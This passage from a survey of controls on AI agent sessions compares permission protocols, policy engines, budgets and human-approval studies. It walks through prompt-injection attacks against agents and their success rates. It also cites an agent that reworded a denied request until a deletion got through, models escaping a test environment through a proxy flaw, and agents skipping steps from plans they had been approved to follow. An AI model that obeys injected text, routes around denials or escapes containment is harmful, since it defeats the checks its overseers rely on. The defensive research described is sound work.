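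Software can check the condition only if the policy and tool descriptions use a restricted logical language, the translation never understates what a call could affect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists the resources it may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data and what the tool may change. Someone has to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool's effects can change while its name and inputs stay the same, for example if it starts forwarding data to an outside service. For a limit on totals, the condition has to cover whole histories of actions.

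### AAuth: keeping the task in words

One way to avoid a bad translation is to leave the task as text and judge each request against it. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) takes this approach. It proposes a protocol in which every agent has its own cryptographic identity. A "person server" represents the user, approves tasks (called "missions") and brokers access to other services. The July 2026 draft makes missions optional.

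The agent proposes a mission as a formatted text description, with an optional list of tools. The user can ask the agent questions, and the user or the person server can edit the description before approving it. The approved record has four required fields: the approver, the agent, the time of approval and the description. It may also list tools that the agent can use without asking each time. A hash of the whole record makes any later change detectable, and the agent sends that hash, but not the text, to the services it contacts.

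In Hardt's example, an agent plans a holiday in Japan for two adults with a budget of about $5,000 and must propose an itinerary before booking. It asks for tools to search the web, book flights and book hotels. The approved list includes web search but not the booking tools, so the agent would have to request permission to use them.

The person server keeps a log of the agent's requests and checks new ones against both the description and the log. It can therefore apply limits that are hard to reduce to a rule, and even limits on totals. If the invoice agent had to ask before posting each entry, a person server could detect that the fortieth adjustment of $490 did not fit the task. However, if the ledger tool were on the approved list, the server would have only the agent's own reports of the entries.

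The text also has to be interpreted every time, by a person, a model or some set of local rules. One person server could reasonably allow a $5,300 trip on a budget of "around $5k" while another refuses it. The hash lets two organisations confirm that they mean the same mission, but not that they would allow the same actions under it.

The AAuth record contains less information for accountability than the OAuth one. Its approver field contains the web address of the person server, so the finance manager's name would have to come from that server's records. It also has no field for an end date, although a description could include one in words.

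### Sapien: a model writes the policy

*Sapien*, a paper from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a system that uses a language model for the translation. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's prompt and the documentation for the available tools, then writes a policy for that one task. It drafts the policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and writes a final version. Finishing before the agent retrieves anything protects the policy from prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text in a document, web page or tool result for an instruction and obeys it. A malicious line in an invoice couldn't change the policy, though it could still mislead the agent.

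As well as fixing the order of tool calls, a Sapien policy can store the result of one call and use it to check a later one. A policy for part of the invoice task might look like this:

```
read_invoices@inv . read_payments .
(post_entry(invoice_id=PREDICATE(was_read),
            amount=PREDICATE(under_500)))*
```

The dots mean "then", `@inv` stores the invoices, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The two predicates are short Python functions that the model also writes. `was_read` would accept an entry only if it refers to one of the stored invoices. This restores the link between adjustments and invoices that was missing from the Mission's permissions. But the star also allows 40 entries of $490. The manager never stated a total, so a model working from the manager's words has no total to include.

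A policy can use a model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions that code can't settle, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The policy's other conditions still apply if someone tricks the model.

The researchers tested Sapien with four models on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, travel and banking systems. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. The researchers compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with one that could use only the tools a model chose for each task.

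To measure security, they assumed an attacker already fully controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy would allow any series of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

| | No policy | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks blocked, range over four models | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks blocked, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
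| Toolathlon attacks blocked, 20 tasks, range over four models | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The Toolathlon results matter more for governing sessions than the AgentDojo results. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a simple list of allowed tools blocks most of them. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves to exploit tools and data that the task does need. Sapien blocked about twice as many of these attacks as the tool list did, but more than a third still got through with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

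Of the attacks that got through on Toolathlon, 84% depended on the meaning of some content. One of the attackers' goals was to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire, in a summary that the agent was supposed to write anyway. A rule about which file the agent may write can't detect that. In the other 16%, the model had written a looser policy than it could have, often by specifying the folder but not the exact file. This is the same kind of loss as the missing date limit in the Mission example, but here nobody had a chance to notice it because no person reviews the policy.

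Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien finished between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the smaller Toolathlon set, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the model guessed about data it hadn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Sapien rarely refused a call on AgentDojo, but the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which it did.

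Writing the policy is also slow, taking an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon. That may be acceptable for a quarterly reconciliation but not for a quick question about one invoice.

These numbers support the claim that a model can turn a clear prompt into fairly tight limits, but they are weaker evidence about unclear prompts. If the user asks an agent to "handle my inbox", Sapien will write a broad policy and leave it to other mechanisms to ask what the user meant. A Sapien policy also has no named approver. The two approaches could be combined, since a Mission may include policies written in another language if the receiving service can evaluate them. But the server would then have to explain a page of Python to the finance manager clearly enough for the manager to give meaningful approval.

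### Tasks whose objects nobody can list in advance

The manager couldn't have listed every invoice, contract and recipient before the session began. For such tasks, McGuinness advises limiting authority with conditions that every object must meet, such as a particular customer, a maximum amount or a range of dates. The separate enforcement layer then checks each object when the agent tries to use it. This works well for the invoices because the date range covers them all without listing each one.

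It works less well for the contracts and the email. The draft's standard constraints cover amounts, issue dates, recipients' domains and tenants (separate customers of a shared system). None of them can express "the vendor whose invoice disagreed with its contract". A company could define its own constraint, but the mail service would need a way to find out which vendor that was. Otherwise the manager has to either permit email to any vendor at the start or approve the recipient later. A Mission's permissions can never grow, so the later approval would create a new Mission or a successor to the old one.

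Zhou and Zhang suggest doing this in stages. The user first approves limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its existing permissions, and asks for more only if it can't find one. The finance manager might first approve reading the invoices, payments and contracts. After the sub-agent found the overcharge, the agent would ask for permission to write to that one vendor. The manager would have to make an extra decision, but would know much more by then.

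Some choices don't need another approval. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice the user has already permitted from information that would expand the permission. If the mandate lets the agent write to "the vendor's contact on file", the company's own directory can supply the address. An instruction in an invoice to copy in somebody else can't add a recipient, however relevant the instruction looks.

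*AAuth Mission*, an earlier draft by Hardt (2026), uses free text to describe missions, also because an agent doesn't know beforehand which resources it will need. Hardt compares this to a military tradition in which commanders set the objective and constraints and leave the method to the unit. The person server then has the difficult job of judging each resource when the agent asks for it.

Sapien can leave part of its policy unwritten until the session is under way. If a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a web page, the first policy permits only fetching that page. After the agent fetches the page, the model writes a further policy for the tasks on it. Writing this policy took between 74 and 196 seconds on average, depending on the model. The researchers argue that it still reflects the user's intent, because the user chose to take the tasks from the page.

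That argument depends on who can edit the page. In the security tests, the researchers assumed that if an attacker controlled the text used to fill a gap, that text would permit every tool call. If a finance manager told the invoice agent to follow the vendor's dispute procedure, the vendor would in effect be writing part of the mandate.

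## Enforcing limits over a whole session

Limits on totals and combinations depend on a record of what the agent has already done, and that record can go out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) shows how a team can exceed its daily limit when two agents' transfers each pass a check against the same running total before the system counts either one.

### What the engine stores between actions

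Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, describe a policy engine that keeps a ledger of permissions that run out. An organisation can give each permission an expiry time, a maximum number of uses, a maximum amount per call and a maximum total. Suppose the invoice agent may post ledger entries of up to $500 each and $2,000 in total. When the agent proposes the $480 correction, the engine works through these steps:

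1. It refuses the call if the organisation has banned the tool.
2. It looks for a matching permission that has not expired and has uses left.
3. It compares the amount with the limit per call and with what remains of the total. If it can't find an amount in the call, the permission doesn't apply.
4. It applies the remaining rules, including rules about where the data in the call came from.
5. If everything passes, it deducts one use and $480, and only then lets the call go out.

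After the entries of $480 and $310, the agent has $1,210 left. The engine deducts each amount before the accounting system processes the entry, so its ledger includes every entry it permitted, even those that later failed. If the accounting system rejected the $480 entry, the engine would still count the $480 as spent.

In the published algorithm, when a limited permission for a tool runs out, the engine falls back on any broad permission for the same tool. An administrator who had once given the agent general access to the ledger could therefore cancel the $2,000 limit without noticing.

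The engine also keeps a record of repeated actions, grouped by their target. If the company names the invoice number as the target, a second correction to the same invoice needs approval even if the amount is different. One wrong entry on each of 40 invoices wouldn't trigger this rule, so the limit on the total has to stop them. The model can't edit either record, and a statement in a document that somebody has approved a payment doesn't create a permission.

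### Forbidden combinations and the Rule of Two

A simple rule about combinations comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published as guidance for developers. It concerns three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should do no more than two of three things within a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. An agent that can do all three could read an attacker's hidden instruction, find something private and send it out. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta intends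 the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

The company's main example is an assistant that manages a user's email. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each message to an unfamiliar recipient. Each option removes or restricts a different property.

The invoice session has all three. Vendors write the invoices, so one could contain an attacker's instruction. The contracts and payment records are private. The ledger entries change state, and the email leaves the company. The finance manager approved only the email, so under the rule the two ledger entries needed approval too.

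An agent can also switch properties during a session. It might browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This doesn't help the invoice agent, because it has to send its email last.

A team of agents can break the Rule of Two even if each member follows it. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built an accounts-payable team of five agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that lets each agent use only the tools its developer granted. One agent reads suppliers' emails, and others check invoices, approve payments and make them. Each agent follows the rule on its own, but the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, whose notes reach the approval and payment agents through a shared ledger.

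Alhindi's software maps which agents can pass text to which others. It then looks for any agent that can change something and can receive both untrusted text and private data. Four of the five agents met these conditions. In 40 runs with a malicious email, the attacker's note reached the coordinating agent in 23, and in 7 of those the agent changed the supplier's bank account.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This works for data that fits in a few fields, but an agent checking a freight surcharge has to read the contract's wording. The experiment used one model and one attack email, so its rates are weak evidence about other teams. The mapping method applies more widely, provided the developer sets the links between agents in advance.

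### Bounded Agents: signed state and six checks

Xabier Muruaga, an independent researcher, describes a fuller system in *Bounded Agents*. At the start of a session, software outside the model creates and signs a record of the agent's scope, its budgets, and the resources and actions permitted for the task. A gateway between the agents and their tools keeps this record and a history of the types of action taken in the session, including those by sub-agents.

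An action goes ahead only if it passes six checks:

1. **Identity:** the agent is a verified participant in the session.
2. **Scope:** the scope covers the type of action, the resource and the data's sensitivity. The action also stays within every budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse a request from another session.
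4. **Approval:** if the action scores above a threshold for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity, somebody has approved that exact action.
5. **Evidence:** the gateway can reach the log and record the action before it happens.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task description set at the start.

Most forbidden combinations are pairs of action types, such as reading data and sending something outside the company. Once an agent has done one, the gateway blocks the other for the rest of the session. Longer forbidden sequences cover indirect routes, such as reading a document, writing its contents elsewhere and sharing the copy internally.

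Muruaga proves a theorem called composition soundness, which states that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. It has three assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types, and the list of forbidden pairs includes such a pair for each outcome.
- The gateway checks actions one at a time.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

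The proof is that an agent can produce a forbidden outcome only by completing one of the listed pairs, and the gateway refuses any action that would complete one. Most of the difficulty is therefore in writing the list. On InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

In the invoice session, a ban on combining reading with external sending would block the email at step 7, even if the agent had read only the vendor's own invoice. The task description can lift the ban if it explicitly authorises both types of action before the session starts. The manager would need this exception, because telling the vendor is part of the job. But the gateway would then also allow an email that quoted the rival's rate.

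The company could define narrower types that separate reading this vendor's contract from reading anybody else's. That would catch the leak, but nobody knew when the session began which vendor's contract would matter.

### Budgets and delegated authority

The signed record sets six budgets, which cover:

- how many times agents may pass authority on
- the total potential damage, or "blast radius"
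- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

None of these is a sum of money in the company's books. The 40 wrong entries of $490 would pass unless the company classed ledger entries as irreversible and limited their number. A limit of four would stop the agent at $1,960, but it would count a $5 correction the same as a $490 one. The six checks also don't examine amounts, so the accounting system would have to enforce the $500 limit on each entry.

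*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes counting each effect against a budget according to the loss expected to remain after any recovery. A ledger entry that the company can reverse would use little of the budget, while an email it can't recall would use more. In the paper's tests, this method allowed more useful work than a flat cap at the same level of safety. Somebody still has to estimate the lasting loss, and an agent might misdescribe an effect or split it into smaller ones.

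*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) notes that software keeping a running total must also match each event to whatever the limit covers. A $2,000 limit could apply to the session, the vendor or the finance manager, and the 40 entries might exceed it in one case but not another.

When an agent delegates, the gateway compares its scope with the new agent's role and grants only what both allow. Muruaga writes the rule like this:

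S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R stands for resources, A for action types, D for data classes and X for forbidden combinations. Permissions can only shrink, and prohibitions can only grow. The sub-agent that checked the freight charges might get the following scope.

| | Main agent | Sub-agent's role | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Invoices, payments, contracts, ledger, mail | Contracts, fuel prices | Contracts |
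| Action types | Read, write, send externally | Read | Read |
| Data classes | Internal, confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Forbidden pairs | Read and delete | Read and publish | Both pairs |

The second theorem, blast radius monotonicity, is that delegation never increases the set of resources an agent can reach within its remaining damage budget. It holds if scope never widens, budget ceilings never rise, each resource has the same damage score for every agent, and a sub-agent starts with at least its parent's consumption counted against its budget.

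Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.40 for a shared confidential document and 0.78 for an external email. By default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. Suppose the main invoice agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2 by step 3. The sub-agent then has a ceiling of 0.7, with 0.5 left to use. If opening each contract uses 0.40, the sub-agent can open one but not a second, and it can't send an external email even if its scope allows that. In the invoice session, the sub-agent opened several companies' contracts. This limit would have stopped it after the first, which might have prevented a leak or kept it from finding the overcharge.

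The theorem allows a sub-agent to have exactly as much reach as its parent, and it covers only a single line of delegation. Two sub-agents with allowances of 0.5 each could together use 1.0, even if their parent had only 0.8 left. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that avoids this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative one.

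### Inserting the attack directly

Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging tasks also used to test Sapien. In an ordinary prompt injection test, attacks may fail only because the model ignored the malicious text. To rule this out, Muruaga's software waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The results cover 609 combinations of a user task and an attack.

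| Type of attack | Succeeded without enforcement | Succeeded with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration of data or money, range over the four domains | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as creating false calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without enforcement because the data they needed wasn't there yet. With enforcement, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as one the user's task needed. The other four deleted a file after reading data, a combination the list did not include.

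These results are good evidence that the gateway blocks the combinations it has rules for, whatever the model does. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who spreads malicious calls over many turns and adapts to refusals, because the test didn't cover that kind of attack. Muruaga separately tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the system, and the gateway blocked 23. The one it missed read data in one session and sent it in another, and each session had its own history.

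The limits also stopped agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks and averaged the results over three runs. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the interactive setting, software simulated a person who granted those approvals.

| Tasks completed | No enforcement | Strict | Interactive |
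|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. The smaller loss depends on someone being available to approve actions. The checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle computer, not counting network delays or the time to write to the log.

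Muruaga also ran Progent, another system that restricts tool calls with rules outside the model. Agents using Progent completed about as many banking and workplace tasks as in the interactive setting. This suggests the loss isn't specific to Muruaga's design.

Alhindi measured something similar on AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks by giving each agent only the functions its task needed. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, task success fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. However, with only 37 tasks, each run three times, the experiment could easily miss a real loss of that size. Alhindi also took the permitted functions from the benchmark's own solutions, and someone setting the limits without knowing the task in advance would probably permit more functions.

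### Permissions that cost more as risk builds up

The agent in these systems usually learns about a limit when the engine refuses a call. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose showing the agent beforehand how much of its budget a permission would use. The agent would start with a few permissions and lease others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each lease would draw on the budget, which refills gradually. The paper reports no experiment, only a short simulation with numbers the researchers chose to make the scheme's behaviour visible.

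Part of the price reflects a permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier, s, then raises the price as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

For the Rule of Two, φ is the fraction of the three risky properties that the session would have after receiving the new permission. With one property, s is 1 / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5, and with two it is 1 / (1 − 2/3), or 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but a separate check refuses the request before the system calculates a price.

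A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it. For example, once an agent has read a private file, the contents remain in its context even if it can no longer open the file. Sub-agents inherit the session's properties.

Suppose the company treats invoices as untrusted input, contracts as sensitive data and email as an external channel. Before anyone opens the contracts, permission to write to the ledger uses 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, units of the budget per minute. After the sub-agent reads them, the same permission uses 3 × 3, or 9, units per minute, even if no agent can open the contracts any longer. At step 7, the agent asks for permission to send email, which would add the third property, so the system refuses no matter how much of the budget is left. If the company also treated ledger entries as changes of state, the refusal would come at step 5.

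Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks some legitimate work. The owner could approve an exception for a particular action, or a trusted program could pass cleaned information to another session. For the invoice task, the second session might receive only the invoice number and the overcharge, then write the email without opening the contracts. A new session wouldn't help if it read the same files again.

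Repeated requests also raise the price. In the simulation, an injected instruction makes a coding agent request access to one private code repository per minute. The total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute by the eighth repository, and the agent can't afford the ninth. The system refuses the agent's attempts to publish the code, including one made after the agent has lost access to all eight repositories.

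The budget limits how long an agent holds powerful permissions, not how much it does with them. An agent that leased ledger access for one minute would use the same amount of its budget whether it posted one entry or 40, so the $490 entries would need a separate limit. The researchers also note that an agent can disclose data in seconds. They don't know whether models would choose permissions that use less of the budget if shown how much each one uses, though the refusals and the budget would apply either way.

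### Restrictions that follow data

Another approach is to track the most sensitive data a session has touched. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this. (This is not the Schneider who described security automata.) The system classifies data as public, internal, confidential or restricted, and some data is also banned from leaving the organisation. The session keeps the highest classification the agent has encountered and any ban, and neither can be relaxed later.

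Before each call, the system revokes the session if any of these conditions holds:

- The agent has already accessed data with a ban and now calls a tool that sends data outside.
- The agent tries to open data with a ban in a session whose tools include one that sends data outside.
- The combined policy drawn up at the start forbids sending data outside, and the agent calls a tool that does so.

In the researchers' example, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employees' salaries. The query succeeds, but the salary data is confidential and may not leave the organisation. When the agent tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

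If the freight contracts carry the same label, the email at step 7 would end the invoice session after both ledger entries had gone through, and the vendor would not be informed. This would happen even if the email contained only the vendor's own invoice number, because these rules don't examine the text. If the session had included the mail tool from the start, the second condition could end it at step 4, before the agent posted anything.

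Ending the session is drastic, but it stops the agent from trying again. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a simulated mailbox, their engine denied an agent's request, but the agent rewrote the details and a later call to permanently delete emails got through.

The Microsoft system also checks the tools' policies before the session begins. The researchers tried every combination of 16 policies. In the default mode, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session, and the system blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from outgoing tools. It blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three.

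These percentages describe the researchers' own catalogue of policies. They don't measure how many attacks the system would stop or how many real tasks would fail. In both modes, the catalogue's email policy was incompatible with every other policy, so the invoice session would never have started.

There is less evidence for tracking during the session, which the researchers demonstrated in only three scenarios. Under their rules, the first phase would have rejected the salary session if that session had declared the database and upload tools together. Tracking is more useful when a file turns out to be more sensitive than the policy for the tool that opened it indicates.

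Schneider and colleagues argue that it is better to block too much than too little, because a company can correct an overly strict policy but can't undo a leak. This argument is reasonable for confidential contracts, but less convincing when the system interrupts a reconciliation, because somebody then has to work out which corrections the agent had already posted.

A more selective system would have to determine whether sensitive information had reached the outgoing message. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, which tracks labels attached to data. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no tracked information had moved, while NeuroTaint flagged one. Across the whole test, FIDES missed 92 of 200 real flows and NeuroTaint missed 13. The test set came from NeuroTaint's developers, so the comparison may favour their system.

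Comparing the contents of outgoing calls with text the agent read earlier can also block harmless actions. When Zhang and colleagues did this, their engine denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. An invoice agent has legitimate reasons to copy an invoice number into an email, but a text match alone can't distinguish that from copying a rival's rate.

### Errors within the limits and actions out of sight

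The $480 entry could correct the wrong invoice and still pass all these controls. Alhindi gives the similar example of an approval agent that approves a false invoice. In the AgentDojo tests, about half of the attacks that still succeeded used the payment function that the user's task needed, but sent the money to the attacker. A rule about recipients could stop many of those payments, but not an agent that misread a freight contract and overpaid the right vendor.

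Coarse action types cause a similar problem. Of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm attacks, 60.4% succeeded against *Bounded Agents* because a single permitted type of action was enough. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two data-export tools were labelled "write" instead of "send externally". Narrower types would help with some attacks but require more rules. For AgentDojo's 32 workplace tools, Muruaga already needed eight action types, seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences.

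Even relaxing a rule can block legitimate work. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) explains that when a permission runs out with use, an early action can use up what a later one needs. Suppose the invoice agent may send one email, and only to the freight vendor. If the company lets it send that email to any business contact, the agent might use it to ask another supplier a question, and then be unable to tell the vendor about the overcharge. The researchers' software compares the old and new permissions before a company adopts the change. Of 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one.

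The engine also can't check actions that don't pass through it. Zhang and colleagues note that an engine may receive a tool call but be unable to observe what other programs or remote services do afterwards. If the accounting system automatically paid any balance the agent corrected, the engine might record the ledger entry but not the payment. For Parkinson and colleagues, the most demanding assumption is that every way the agent can act goes through the system that issues permissions. A tool that keeps an old access token could break this assumption even after the agent's own permissions expired.

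An agent might also escape through a flaw in the enforcement software. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was its only exit. One reason to use the seL4 kernel is that there are mathematical proofs that it enforces its access rules in specific configurations. But Alhindi's prototype uses a configuration the proofs don't cover, and the program that connects the agents to the language model runs outside seL4.

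## What a human approval covers

Several of the policy engines described above refer an action to a person when their rules don't determine whether to allow it. How much that person's approval permits depends on what they saw and on how tightly the software ties the approval to what the agent does next.

### Actions, plans, classes and mandates

In the invoice session, the finance manager approved one email. The company could instead have asked the manager to approve the agent's plan, a rule for all small ledger entries, or the whole reconciliation within fixed limits.

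| The manager approves | What the manager sees | What it unlocks | When it should lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The email's recipient and text | That email | When it goes out, or if anything in it changes |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The start of the work | When the work ends or the plan changes |
| A class of actions | A rule, such as "allow ledger entries under $500" | Every later action that fits the rule | At the end of the session, or when somebody removes the rule |
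| A wider mandate | The task, its resources, its limits and its end date | Any steps within the limits | At the end date, or when a budget runs out |

In Claude Code, accepting a plan also changes the session's permission setting. The user can choose to keep reviewing every edit, or choose automatic mode, which can let the agent work unattended for a long time. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that accepting a plan does not give the agent blanket permission to use any method.

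An accepted plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review plans both in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex and in a tool that lets reviewers comment on individual assumptions. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans with nobody intervening. They failed to follow 7 of the 18 developer requests in the ordinary plans that the researchers could check afterwards, mostly promised tests and final checks, compared with 2 of 33 with the new tool. One agent with an ordinary plan stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes, but its server-side code still passed every test of the requested behaviour.

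For classes of actions, the last column of the table is often wrong in practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that Copilot's command-line agent and Codex let users approve something once, for a session, or for longer. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session started without the permissions from earlier sessions, but an old session still had its permissions when the user reopened it.

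*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) gives an example of approving a mandate. Its agent runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before a campaign starts, a scientist sees a card listing the sample wells the agent may use, the objective, the number of injections and the method. Nothing reaches the instrument until the scientist approves the card. After that, the software checks each submission against the card instead of asking again. This works because the scientist can list the wells beforehand, which the finance manager couldn't have done with the vendor.

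### The reviewer's load

If an agent asks for approval 200 times and the manager spends 30 seconds on each request, the approvals take 100 minutes, which may be longer than reconciling the invoices by hand.

Thirty seconds per decision is a reasonable guess for somebody who reads the evidence. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a bare prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the session. At those speeds, 200 prompts would take roughly 54 or 129 minutes. In the simulation in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approving every action spent about 8 seconds on each, so 200 prompts would take 26 minutes.

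Many people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run.

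### What the 93% figure is evidence for

Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

Neither number measures how well people review. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful reviewer also approves 97%. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many requests were bad and how many of the bad ones they approved. The figures do show that a prompt rarely stops anything, so people spend nearly all their time on prompts approving them. They also leave out people who have turned permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start that way.

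Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Closer scrutiny may explain the gap, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and sending one back for changes is a normal part of planning. When Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

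A long run of approvals is a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that the user may have approved out of tiredness or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat those approvals as permission to make the same decision for them in future.

### How often reviewers catch a bad action

Experiments can answer the question that approval rates can't, because the researchers know which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, and the dangerous command didn't run even if they approved it.

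The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness probably explains the drop, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read carefully. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

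*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests whether better prompts help. Eighty volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent requested approval to send a file it had built from raw invoice rows.

| The reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
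|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It linked each statement to the events behind it, and the reviewer decided whether sending the attachment would break the instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the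 two fuller interfaces approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's study, with one bad command among many ordinary ones, is closer to a normal working day.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its reviewer is still paying attention. The company could occasionally show the finance manager a correction to a nonexistent invoice, and cancel it before it reached the ledger. The paper also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. The finance manager wants the reconciliation finished, so someone else might be a better reviewer for the larger entries.

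### Tying an approval to one exact action

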